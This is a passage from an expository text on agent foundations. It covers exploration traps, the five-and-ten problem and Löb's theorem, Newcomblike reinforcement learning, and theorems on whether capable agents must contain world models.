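Kosoy replied that a learner can also reason, so an agent that has learned enough to know that nuclear war would be terrible doesn't need to start one to find out. On this view, dangers in a favourable world come in layers, and an agent can safely learn enough from each layer to avoid the traps in the next. The ozone case fits, since chemists predicted the damage from theory, and several governments restricted the chemicals in spray cans years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The critic doubted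 that the real world is reliably like this, and would rather give the agent a good prior than ask for a guarantee that covers every environment in a broad class. The layered version seems more plausible than the original, but it comes close to assuming that the necessary knowledge arrives in time, which is what it should explain.

### How much an agent has to know in advance

An agent can avoid traps without a full description of its environment, but what it knows must be very reliable. Suppose somebody tells the agent which of the two doors is good, and is right 90% of the time. If the agent follows this advice, its expected regret falls from 0.5T to 0.1T, which still grows in proportion to T. To reduce expected regret to √T, the chance of a wrong choice must be at most 1/√T, which is 1% for a future of 10,000 steps and 0.1% for a million.

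Several tips of the same quality can achieve this if they come before the choice and their errors are independent. If the agent goes with the majority, five tips are enough for a future of 10,000 steps, and nine are enough for a million.

An agent that knows one safe policy can't learn well unless it also knows which departures from that policy are harmless. The agent that can earn 0.6 where it stands already has a safe policy, but its worst-case regret is still 0.24T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe two algorithms that meet initially unknown safety limits without asking anyone. Both start with a policy that satisfies the limits by a margin, observe the safety cost of their actions, and get periodic resets.

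The 2025 paper suggests that an agent without a mentor might learn from harm that isn't catastrophic, as someone who has had food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Its theorems don't cover this case. Such learning could work only if the agent knew in advance that minor harms come before major ones and resemble them. At the two doors, the agent has no earlier minor harm to learn from.

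## Why can choice be harder for an agent that knows the whole world, itself included?

An agent that knows its environment can avoid traps and doesn't need to explore, as long as it acts on that environment from outside. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so a complete description of the environment also describes the agent. If the environment is deterministic, the agent can in principle work out in advance what it will do. This makes it harder to determine what would happen if the agent did something else, and any choice depends on knowing that.

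### Actions the agent knows it won't take

Agents often compare actions by the results they expect given each one. The probability of result B given action A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it won't take action A, the probability of any outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined. A chess program avoids this problem because the rules of chess give the result of every legal move and leave out the program that chooses the moves.

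Standard logic gives too many answers about what would follow from an action the agent won't take. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false. Suppose an agent is going to take a $5 bill and leave a $10 bill. Then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" are both true. Once the agent has proved that it will take the $5, it can prove either sentence in one more step.

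### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant use two short programs to show how such sentences can mislead an agent. The agent must take either $5 or $10 and cares only about the money. The world program, U, works as follows:

- If A outputs 10, output 10.
- If A outputs 5, output 5.

The agent program, A, can refer to U's code and its own:

1. Spend a fixed time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
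2. If there is a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it must first prove that the $5 is better.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as standard arithmetic. One might expect a system like this to prove, for every sentence P, that if P is provable then P is true. Löb showed that it can do so only for sentences it can prove anyway. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

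□(□P → P) → □P.

To see why, take a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable, and from the two together it can prove P. By assumption, the system has a proof that P is true if P is provable, so it can conclude that if S is provable, P is true. This conclusion is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S, and P follows.

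In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The world program outputs 5 too, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half of P starts from a false condition and is also true.
5. P is therefore true. These steps use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them itself and prove "if P is provable, then P".
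6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The search has a time limit, so a complete version of the argument uses a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It can also prove from the world program that if A = 10 then U = 10. Together with P, this implies that the agent won't take the $10, which is correct. Its mistake is to treat a true "if" sentence as a prediction of what would happen if it took the $10. Thinking longer doesn't help, because P is a theorem and any check will confirm it.

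The agent above takes the $10 by default and the $5 when it finds a proof, so its design might seem to force the result. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever comparison it finds. It takes the $10 here because the legitimate proof is very short. But a programmer could rewrite the world program to do the same thing in a more complicated way. This would lengthen the legitimate proof but hardly affect the misleading one, which bypasses the complications.

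The "chicken rule" can repair proof-based agents. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. Suppose an agent with this rule could prove P. It could then prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would make it take the $10, so the system would have proved something false. Therefore, if the system proves only truths and the agent searches for long enough, there is no proof of P to mislead it.

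The essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* discusses Troll Bridge, a case where the chicken rule backfires. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying, but if it crosses only because the rule made it, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to the explosion, only the rule could make it cross, so the troll would blow up the bridge if it did. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that crossing leads to the explosion. It therefore never crosses, although it could cross safely.

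### Why a little uncertainty is not enough

The problem remains even though real agents are never quite certain what they will do, since their hardware might fail. If an agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the misleading proof still works on the assumption that it does. Even if the agent correctly expects $10 from the larger bill in the other 5% of cases, its estimate for that bill is only $0.50 (0.95 × $0 + 0.05 × $10).

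A small chance of error also makes P(B | A) well defined, but not necessarily useful. In the cosmic-ray example from Soares and Fallenstein, only a damaged agent takes the best action. If that action is taking the $10 and the damage costs $1,000 to repair, the agent expects taking the $10 to leave it $990 worse off, so it takes the $5. But taking the $10 is correlated with damage only because an undamaged agent always takes the $5.

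An agent might also be unsure of its action because it hasn't finished thinking. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, tested this idea on agents that use logical induction, in which a reasoner's probabilities are prices in a market of bets. Each day the agent uses the market to estimate its utility given each action. Taking the $5 gives a utility of 0.5, and taking the $10 gives 1. Suppose one trader has most of the money and bets that utility will be about 0.5 if the agent takes the $5 and about 0 if it takes the $10. The agent then takes the $5. The trader was right about the $5, and it gets its stake back on the other bet because the agent didn't take the $10. The trader loses no money, so it can make the same bets the next day.

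Garrabrant concludes that some logical inductors, though not necessarily all, lead the agent to take the $5 in the long run. In a reply to the post, Sam Eisenstat explains that making the inductor respect simple proofs about what each bill is worth can fix this example. The fix doesn't help with decisions where the agent can't find such proofs and has to generalise from experience.

### Learning from forced exploration

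Garrabrant's own fix is to make the agent explore. If the market gives an action a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that action. With ε at 1%, the rich trader can no longer rely on the agent leaving the $10. The agent sometimes takes it, which settles the trader's bets about the $10, and the trader loses money on them. In the long run, the agent takes the $5 in at most a fraction ε of its decisions.

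An ordinary reinforcement learner does much the same when it occasionally acts at random. It can learn in a few tries which bill is worth more, without reasoning about its own code. Demski and Garrabrant require exploration to be unpredictable because an agent that could predict its exploration might treat it as a separate case and learn nothing about its usual choices.

Forced exploration is dangerous where there are traps, so *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* favors agents that explore only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring. However, this gives weaker guarantees about what they learn.

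Some theorists also object to exploration itself. A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, a post about the same problem, calls it a hack and argues that an agent that hasn't finished thinking should already have enough uncertainty to choose well. Another commenter replies that most algorithms for slot-machine problems rely on exploration. But those problems have many rounds, so what the agent learns from a bad choice can improve later ones. In a single decision, exploration only gives meaning to questions about what would happen if the agent chose differently.

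Even with many rounds, exploration can teach the wrong lesson, as it did for the would-be security guard whose rare, random thefts paid off although a policy of stealing would not. Garrabrant gives a version with numbers. The agent's utility is

(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is 5 or 10 and P(A = 5) is the probability that the agent's own market gives to its taking the 5. An agent that always takes the 5, and is known to, gets 0.105. One that always takes the 10 gets 0.01. But whatever the market predicts, taking the 10 on a given day adds 0.005, and the market can't tell which days are exploratory. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and loses about nine-tenths of what it could have had.

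### When the environment responds to a policy

In a Newcomblike problem, something in the environment predicts the agent's choice or reasons as the agent does. The name comes from a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, agents who take one box average $900,000 and those who take both average $101,000. Yet taking both gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains.

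Aryal and colleagues gave their infra-Bayesian agent a smaller version, with $10 and $1. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, α, so it has nothing to learn. If it takes one box with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, and the average reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

This rises with p if α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it. Full knowledge causes no difficulty here, because the agent can compare policies directly using a formula for the reward of each.

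Other familiar results do fail. In a known MDP, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal, because randomising only averages the returns of deterministic policies. This assumes that an action's reward doesn't depend on the policy that chose it. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and studies "Newcomblike decision processes", in which rewards and transitions can depend on the agent's policy as well as on its state and action.

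They use a puzzle called Death in Damascus as an example. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and has chosen the city by predicting the agent's policy. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. If it goes to Damascus with probability p, Death does too, so the agent's average reward is

p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

This is 0 for either deterministic policy and reaches its maximum of 5 when p is one half, so every optimal policy in this environment randomises. A fixed list of actions can therefore do worse than a random policy, even though the agent knows exactly how Death will respond.

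A policy also covers situations that don't arise, and what the agent would do in them can affect how well it does. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she would always show a low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she should want to commit to hiding her card, although once she sees a low card she would do better to show it.

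Under updateless decision theory, an agent does what it would have committed to before it made its observations. This requires an earlier self that could foresee every situation. Garrabrant doesn't know how to extend the idea to logical inductors, because they have no fixed prior to go back to.

### What value-based learners do

Bell and colleagues think that environments of this sort are common. If a self-driving car chose at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively, careful driving would probably get better results, since other drivers wouldn't know which style to expect. But if drivers learn that cars of a certain type are always careful, they may cut them off, which makes the cars' journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite reports that people bully cautious cars.

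They ask what happens to learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one that looks best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p earns 10p on average when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Its overall average is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But whatever p is, taking both earns 5 more in the learner's records, so the learner moves towards taking both and ends up with 5. The Bellman equation, which dynamic programming relies on, also fails. It requires the value of the best policy to equal the value of the best action under that policy, but here the policy is worth 10 and the action 15.

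A policy is "ratifiable" if every action it might take is a best action for an agent that follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided its estimates become accurate for the policy it settles on and its chance of choosing an inferior action falls to zero. If some other action were better, the learner would eventually discover this from its accurate estimates and stop following the policy. The table includes a coordination game between the agent and another player who follows the same policy. Each earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ.

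| Problem | Best policy and average reward | Ratifiable policies and average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: 10 | Both boxes: 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time: 5 | Each city half the time: 5 |
| Coordination game | Always a: 2 | Always a: 2; always b: 1; a one-third of the time: 2/3 |

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner takes the action that currently looks best almost every time, so it can never split its choices evenly. Death goes to whichever city the learner favours, so the learner keeps switching its preference. With 1% exploration, it averages about 0.2 per round, while an even split would average 5.

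A "softmax" learner does better, because its probability of taking an action rises gradually with the action's estimated value. In a variant where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that softmax learners reliably settled on that policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But they built a three-action problem in which such learners almost surely never settle. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss is 10 times as bad as a win is good, and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. In experiments, learners kept cycling between moves, but they haven't proved that the cycling never stops.

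A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker condition, since only the actions it still takes must be equally good. If it happens to settle early on taking one box and never takes both again, it can keep earning 10, and more exploration would make it worse off.

A more systematic remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies. A learner that spent long enough on each of three policies, taking one box never, half the time or always, would record averages of 5, 7.5 and 10 respectively. Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical this is. With two actions in each of ten states, a learner has only 20 action values to estimate, but 1,024 deterministic policies and infinitely many random ones.

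Rewards that come from a person can complicate choice further. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who calculates the expected utility of each action. The agent's behaviour can then depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose testing learners in many environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across these environments.

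### Agents that predict their own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent predicts its own actions. It has a prior over "universes", each describing the environment and the agent's behaviour together, and it updates on what it does as well as on what it sees. The prior must give every possible history and action a positive probability, because conditioning on something with probability zero would mean dividing zero by zero. Including one universe in which everything happens at random, even the agent's actions, is enough to meet this requirement.

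Such an agent can treat its choice as evidence about other agents like it. Take the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose the agent gives probability c to its opponent being an exact copy, and otherwise expects the opponent to cooperate with probability q. Its expected rewards are

- for cooperating, 2c + 2q(1 − c);
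- for defecting, c + (1 + 2q)(1 − c).

Cooperating is better if c is above one half, whatever q is.

The paper applies this to two identical agents that play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. Suppose each starts with a 10% probability that the other is a copy (c = 10%) and expects an unrelated player to defect half the time. Both defect at first. A copy would always make the same move, so each round in which their moves match doubles the odds that the opponent is a copy. After four rounds the odds have risen from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64%, and both agents cooperate from then on. With other priors, they may defect forever.

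If the true universe has a positive prior probability, the agents' predictions become accurate for the histories that occur. Their beliefs about actions they don't take can still be wrong, so a dogmatic prior like the one that misleads AIXI can mislead these agents too. As with the cosmic rays, a positive probability ensures that an agent has a prediction for such an action, but not that the prediction is correct.

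Treating actions as evidence can also be expensive. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that trades shares and faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, demands $100 million if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse to pay, or if there is no scandal and the agent would pay. When the demand arrives, the agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though it has no effect on whether there is one. This agent loses $100.2 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $0.6 million.

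### Does the puzzle come from how people pose it?

Many philosophers think that an agent should consider only what its action causes. In causal decision theory, one sets the action directly, ignores whatever would normally have produced it, and works out the effects. If we set A to 10 in the five-and-ten problem, the world program outputs 10, whatever the agent can prove about itself. An agent following this theory also refuses to pay the researcher. It takes both of Newcomb's boxes and defects against an exact copy of itself, and many decision theorists accept these results. They argue that the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, and that the predictor's reward for one-boxers doesn't show that two-boxers chose badly.

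Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that this is the standard academic view, but they object that the theory doesn't explain how to find "the action" in a full description of the world. A detailed model of a computer contains transistors but no separate item for the decision. If the computer might overheat while it thinks, a model without the transistors may omit something important. They also reject the theory's results in cases where other agents can predict the choice. Suppose a blackmailer releases a virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. Once the virus is out, causal decision theory recommends paying. A blackmailer who can predict this has a reason to release the virus, but would not target an agent that never pays.

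Some of the disagreement about Newcomb's problem depends on how one states it. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions, the predictor foresees the agent's action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor doesn't foresee. The reward then depends only on the action, so the problem is an ordinary MDP, and an ordinary learner would find that taking one box pays more and do that. They think their version is more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions while others read the probabilities from its code.

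Demski and Garrabrant consider a similar objection to the five-and-ten problem. Someone outside the world program can put different agents into it and see which earns more, so the agent's confusion may only reflect how the theorist set up the problem. They reply that an outside observer has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which solves most of the problem. An agent inside the world can't observe that division. People still take the $10 easily, even when they know in advance that they will. If asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might say something odd, such as that they would have to be blind, but they still judge taking it to be worse. Demski and Garrabrant think people are doing something that theorists can't yet describe.

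*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers the view that "what if" questions have no objectively correct answers. On this view, an agent can start with almost any beliefs about actions it doesn't take, much as it can start with almost any prior. The main requirement is that its beliefs about the actions it does take match what happens. At Troll Bridge, such an agent can still expect to cross safely, because a proof about crossing doesn't determine what it must expect.

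The essay rejects this view because the agent may never learn from a repeated Newcomb problem. Suppose it takes one box and finds $10. It can conclude that taking both would have given it $11, and no observation contradicts this. The essay also argues that if the agent's "what if" beliefs differed from its ordinary conditional expectations, a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets that it would accept but was certain to lose. It proposes that the two should agree in situations that really arise but may differ inside a hypothetical argument such as the one at Troll Bridge. Nobody had worked out such a theory when the essay appeared.

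In a discussion below the essay, its author accepts that reinforcement learners may handle cases like Troll Bridge without any such theory, because they eventually discard hypotheses that lead to bad choices. The author still pursues one because a capable learner probably reasons logically somewhere inside, and its success wouldn't explain how that reasoning avoids the trap.

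## Must a successful agent contain a model of its environment?

An agent that achieves one goal in one known, deterministic environment may contain only a list of actions, so we can infer very little about what is inside it from its success. We can conclude more about an agent that can achieve many different goals. Theorems published since 2024 show that, under certain assumptions, the behaviour of such an agent contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. Nobody has proved that the agent must also keep this information in a separate part and use it to plan.

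### One goal in one environment

Someone who knows the code of the ten-press combination lock could build a machine that makes those ten presses in order and does nothing else. No agent can open the lock in fewer presses, since some fixed list of actions does as well as any policy in a known deterministic environment. The machine holds 10 bits of information about the lock, but nothing in it predicts what a wrong press would do. An agent with a complete model of the lock would make the same ten presses, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart.

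In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem", often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows much less. It proves, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, and that policy counts as the model even if it takes the same action in every state. The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and some people use it so broadly that any policy implicitly contains one.

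*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions. For a very broad class of rewards, learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a single goal gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy reveals only a tiny part of it.

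### Many environments

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asked whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a world model and a search process. Alex Altair then led a small team that tried to make the question precise. Their account, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, divides an agent's structure into a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

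The Dovetail note *Agent* gives an informal argument that success in varied environments requires a model. Actions that help in one environment can do harm in another, so a system that reliably does well in all of them must use its observations to work out which one it is in. For example, a fixed list of ten presses opens only one of the 1,024 possible locks. A machine that efficiently opens any lock that has lights must remember which presses were right, so by the end its memory contains the code.

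The environments must also differ in ways that no simple rule can handle. Mazes without loops, an example from Altair's team, don't meet this condition. A system that always keeps to the left wall will get through every one of them without a map or any memory of where it has been.

A look-up table is a more general problem for the argument. It lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, so it can copy any agent's behaviour over a limited time without containing a world model or planner. Altair's team propose two ways to exclude such tables.

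The first is to limit the length of a system's description. If each step brings one of two observations, a table for 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰ rows. A much shorter program that performs as well must compress the table, and the hope is that the compressed version has the structure of an agent. The limit can't be too strict, because a ten-line program may be unable to do the task.

The second is to require robustness. Any finite table will fail in a large enough class of environments, because some observations will have no row in the table. A system that can model new environments and plan in them may still do well.

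The team would like a formula that takes the size of a machine-learning model, how long it has run and how well it has performed, and gives the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. They say they have neither a theorem nor a precise conjecture, mainly because nobody has defined "amount of agent structure". The later theorems about world models don't fill this gap. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that either answer would be useful for safety. If reliable performance does require agent structure, tests of behaviour could show how agentic a system is. If it doesn't, some systems could perform reliably in many environments without being agents, and they might be less dangerous.

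In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint describes a planner that would be hard to divide into a modelling part and a planning part. It starts with any plan, draws several possible models of the world at random, and scores each by how well it fits the data. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in those models, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, and repeats this with new models. Flint expects it to arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out how probable each model is and then plans, but it never stores a settled view of the world. This method generally needs more computation, so the most efficient planners might still keep modelling and planning separate.

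Flint also suggests possible counterexamples, such as a virus that plans nothing but makes people all over the world cough. Another commenter replies that a virus that doesn't evolve will stop working when people develop immunity or vaccines. If it does evolve, we have to ask whether natural selection has a world model, and neither commenter is sure the concept applies. Wentworth says the problem was always meant to include robustness.

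### Agents that adapt to changes

Theorists have made more progress on the narrower question of what information a successful agent must have. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that must keep making good decisions after its environment changes. They prove that an agent whose regret stays low across a large set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data, and that an optimal agent must have learned an exact one.

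Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to carry an umbrella. If somebody jams the needle at "rain", the agent should ignore it, but if the season changes, the needle is still useful. An agent that responds correctly to many such changes must have the information that the weather moves the needle and not the other way round. An observer can recover this information from how the agent's decisions change.

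The agent in this theorem is told what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that the main theorems in this area all give the agent a label for its task or environment, and that the observer extracts the model by varying the label. In an unknown environment there may be no label. The agent then has only its own history to rely on, so its memory must contain whatever it has worked out about which environment it is in.

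### Many goals

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without an internal one. Many successful "model-free" agents learn what to do without an explicit prediction of what will happen. Richens and colleagues ask whether such agents can really do without a model, and their answer depends on how varied their goals are. (The conference proceedings list the paper as *General agents need world models*.)

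The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. The agent follows a deterministic policy that depends on its history and its current goal. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

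The theorem says that an observer who can see what the agent would do for each goal can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this limit for a transition with a true probability of 0.8.

| Depth of goals | Agent with at least 90% of the best success rate | Agent with at least 10% of the best success rate |
|---|---|---|
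| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

An agent that does poorly compared with the best can therefore still reveal an accurate model, if its goals are long enough.

In the proof, the observer estimates each probability from a series of bets the agent makes. In the cliff example, the risky climb moves the agent up with probability 0.8. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can start with one action and then succeed at the climb at most k times in ten tries, or start with a different action and then succeed more than k times. The agent's first action shows which outcome it is betting on. For k = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68%, so an optimal agent bets on "more". For k = 8, the chance of at most eight is 62%, so it bets on "at most". From this switch, the observer can infer that the true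 probability is between about 0.74 and 0.84, without watching any climbs. A less reliable agent may switch a little earlier or later, which makes the estimate less precise.

If transitions are deterministic, every P is 0 or 1, so P(1 − P) is zero and the estimates are exact for any depth above 1 and any δ below 1. The agent can't bet on an impossible outcome, because it would then have no chance of success, which would violate the assumption that it is competent. In a deterministic environment, an agent may need only a list of actions to achieve one goal, but it needs a complete map to achieve a wide enough range of goals. However, an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that an event is impossible, because an optimal agent given 50 tries bets that the event will never occur whenever its probability is below about 1.4%.

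The theorem does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. An agent that wants a prize on the next step would go left whether left and right led to the prize with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 or of 0.02 and 0.01. It only has to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

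The theorem applies whether the agent started with a description of its environment or had to learn about it. For an agent that had to learn, the theorem implies that becoming good at a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model. If the agent can't get the necessary data, as may happen in much of the real world, it isn't guaranteed to succeed at such tasks.

### A test of the method

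Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, had them choose between goals, and compared the probabilities recovered from those choices with the true ones. With 500 steps, the average error was 0.17 for goals up to depth 10 and 0.16 for goals up to depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the corresponding errors were 0.07 and 0.03. Deeper goals reduced the error more for the better-trained agents, presumably because the poorly trained ones had inaccurate models.

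Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked. However, these agents planned with explicit models learned from the data, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour alone when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

The theorem also doesn't show how an agent uses the information, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The bets for all 2,000 possible transitions in this environment, with 50 tries each, would fit in a table of about 100,000 entries. An agent that looked up its first action in such a table would reveal as much about the environment as one that calculated the odds. The table would contain the transition probabilities in an unusual format, but the agent wouldn't plan with them.

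### How far the result extends

An agent that answers each bet by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet nobody can learn about the environment from its choices. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that if an agent always has more than half the best possible chance (δ < 1/2), its model can be recovered from its choices even if they are partly random.

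Cifuentes also needs far fewer goals, because simpler bets are enough. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2. An optimal agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21) than on one success, but would choose one success over eight failures in a row (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17). These choices show that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. For an optimal agent, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the 1/√n in the original bound.

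The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, but two assumptions weaken this result. First, the goals refer to real states that the agent may be unable to see, so it can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to observations and all states looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know anything about the transitions. Second, the agent has no deadline, so it can place its bet and then move at random until it has made enough tries. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

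*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that regret is low on average over the goals in a test. If one side of a bet has a 75% chance and the other 25%, an agent that picks the less likely side with probability w loses a fraction 2w/3 of the best possible success rate. An agent that loses at most 10% therefore picks the less likely side at most 15% of the time. For partly hidden environments, Nayebi defines the bets in terms of future observations. The agent's memory must then distinguish between histories that make different observations likely, but it need not distinguish between hidden states that don't affect the bets.

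These results cover only what the goals test, and Nayebi notes that no theorem can show that an agent must represent anything else. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that an agent competent at a limited set of tasks has a partial model covering the actions relevant to those tasks. Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. For example, an agent that records the weather and the barometer reading at the same moments can plan for any goal using the probabilities of what comes next, but those probabilities almost never show which of the two causes the other.

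Even exact transition probabilities don't settle every counterfactual. Suppose two slot machines each pay out half the time, and an agent plays the left one and loses. If the machines always pay out together, it would also have lost on the right, but if exactly one pays out in each round, it would have won. The probabilities for each action are the same in both cases. In a deterministic environment, the transition rule settles such counterfactuals because it gives exactly one result for each action.

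### Searching in a map or in the world

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control, both of which people call optimisation. Simulated annealing, an algorithm that scores one candidate solution after another, is an example of selection. A bad candidate does no harm, because only the final choice matters. A heat-seeking missile is an example of control, because it flies only once and each turn affects both the result and the remaining options. An agent that knows its environment can use selection before it acts, but one that doesn't has to treat even its experiments as control, since it bears their consequences.

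Powerful controllers often use selection internally. A chess program can't take back a move in a real game, but it compares many moves in its model of the game before making one.

Selection doesn't always need a model, though, since evolution tries out its candidates in the real world. Wentworth therefore thinks it is more useful to ask whether a search takes place in a map or in the territory. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks one at a time on a balance, which is a search in the territory. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the results in a spreadsheet and look for the best entry, which is a search in a map. The steps of the search can be the same in both cases.

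The balance takes less effort for a single task, and errors in the spreadsheet can't affect it. But someone can make the spreadsheet before they know the task, then use it to find the lightest rock or a set of rocks with a given total weight. This helps to explain why models are more useful to agents with varied goals. The effort of making a model is easier to justify when the agent can use it many times. The model also has to record the right properties, and a list of weights won't help find the most beautiful rock.

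Flint describes a computer that deploys simple robots each day, keeps the designs that collected the most of some resource, and deploys more like them. To speed up the search, its builders train a predictor on video of the robots and have the computer search instead for designs predicted to do well. The faster system clearly has a world model, but it is hard to say where one would be in the slower system.

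### What varied training favours

Developers decide how varied an agent's training is. Richens and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks may force an agent to learn a model of its environment, which could then help it with tasks it wasn't trained for. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that making training more varied without using more computation will favour strategies that work across environments.

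The lock with lights shows why this is plausible. Suppose an agent can practise for a million presses. If it uses them all on one lock, it only has to memorise ten presses. If it divides them among all 1,024 locks, it gets fewer than 1,000 presses with each. Pressing left at the third position then helps with half the locks and hurts with the rest, but switching buttons after the lights go out helps with every lock, so practice with any of them reinforces that habit.

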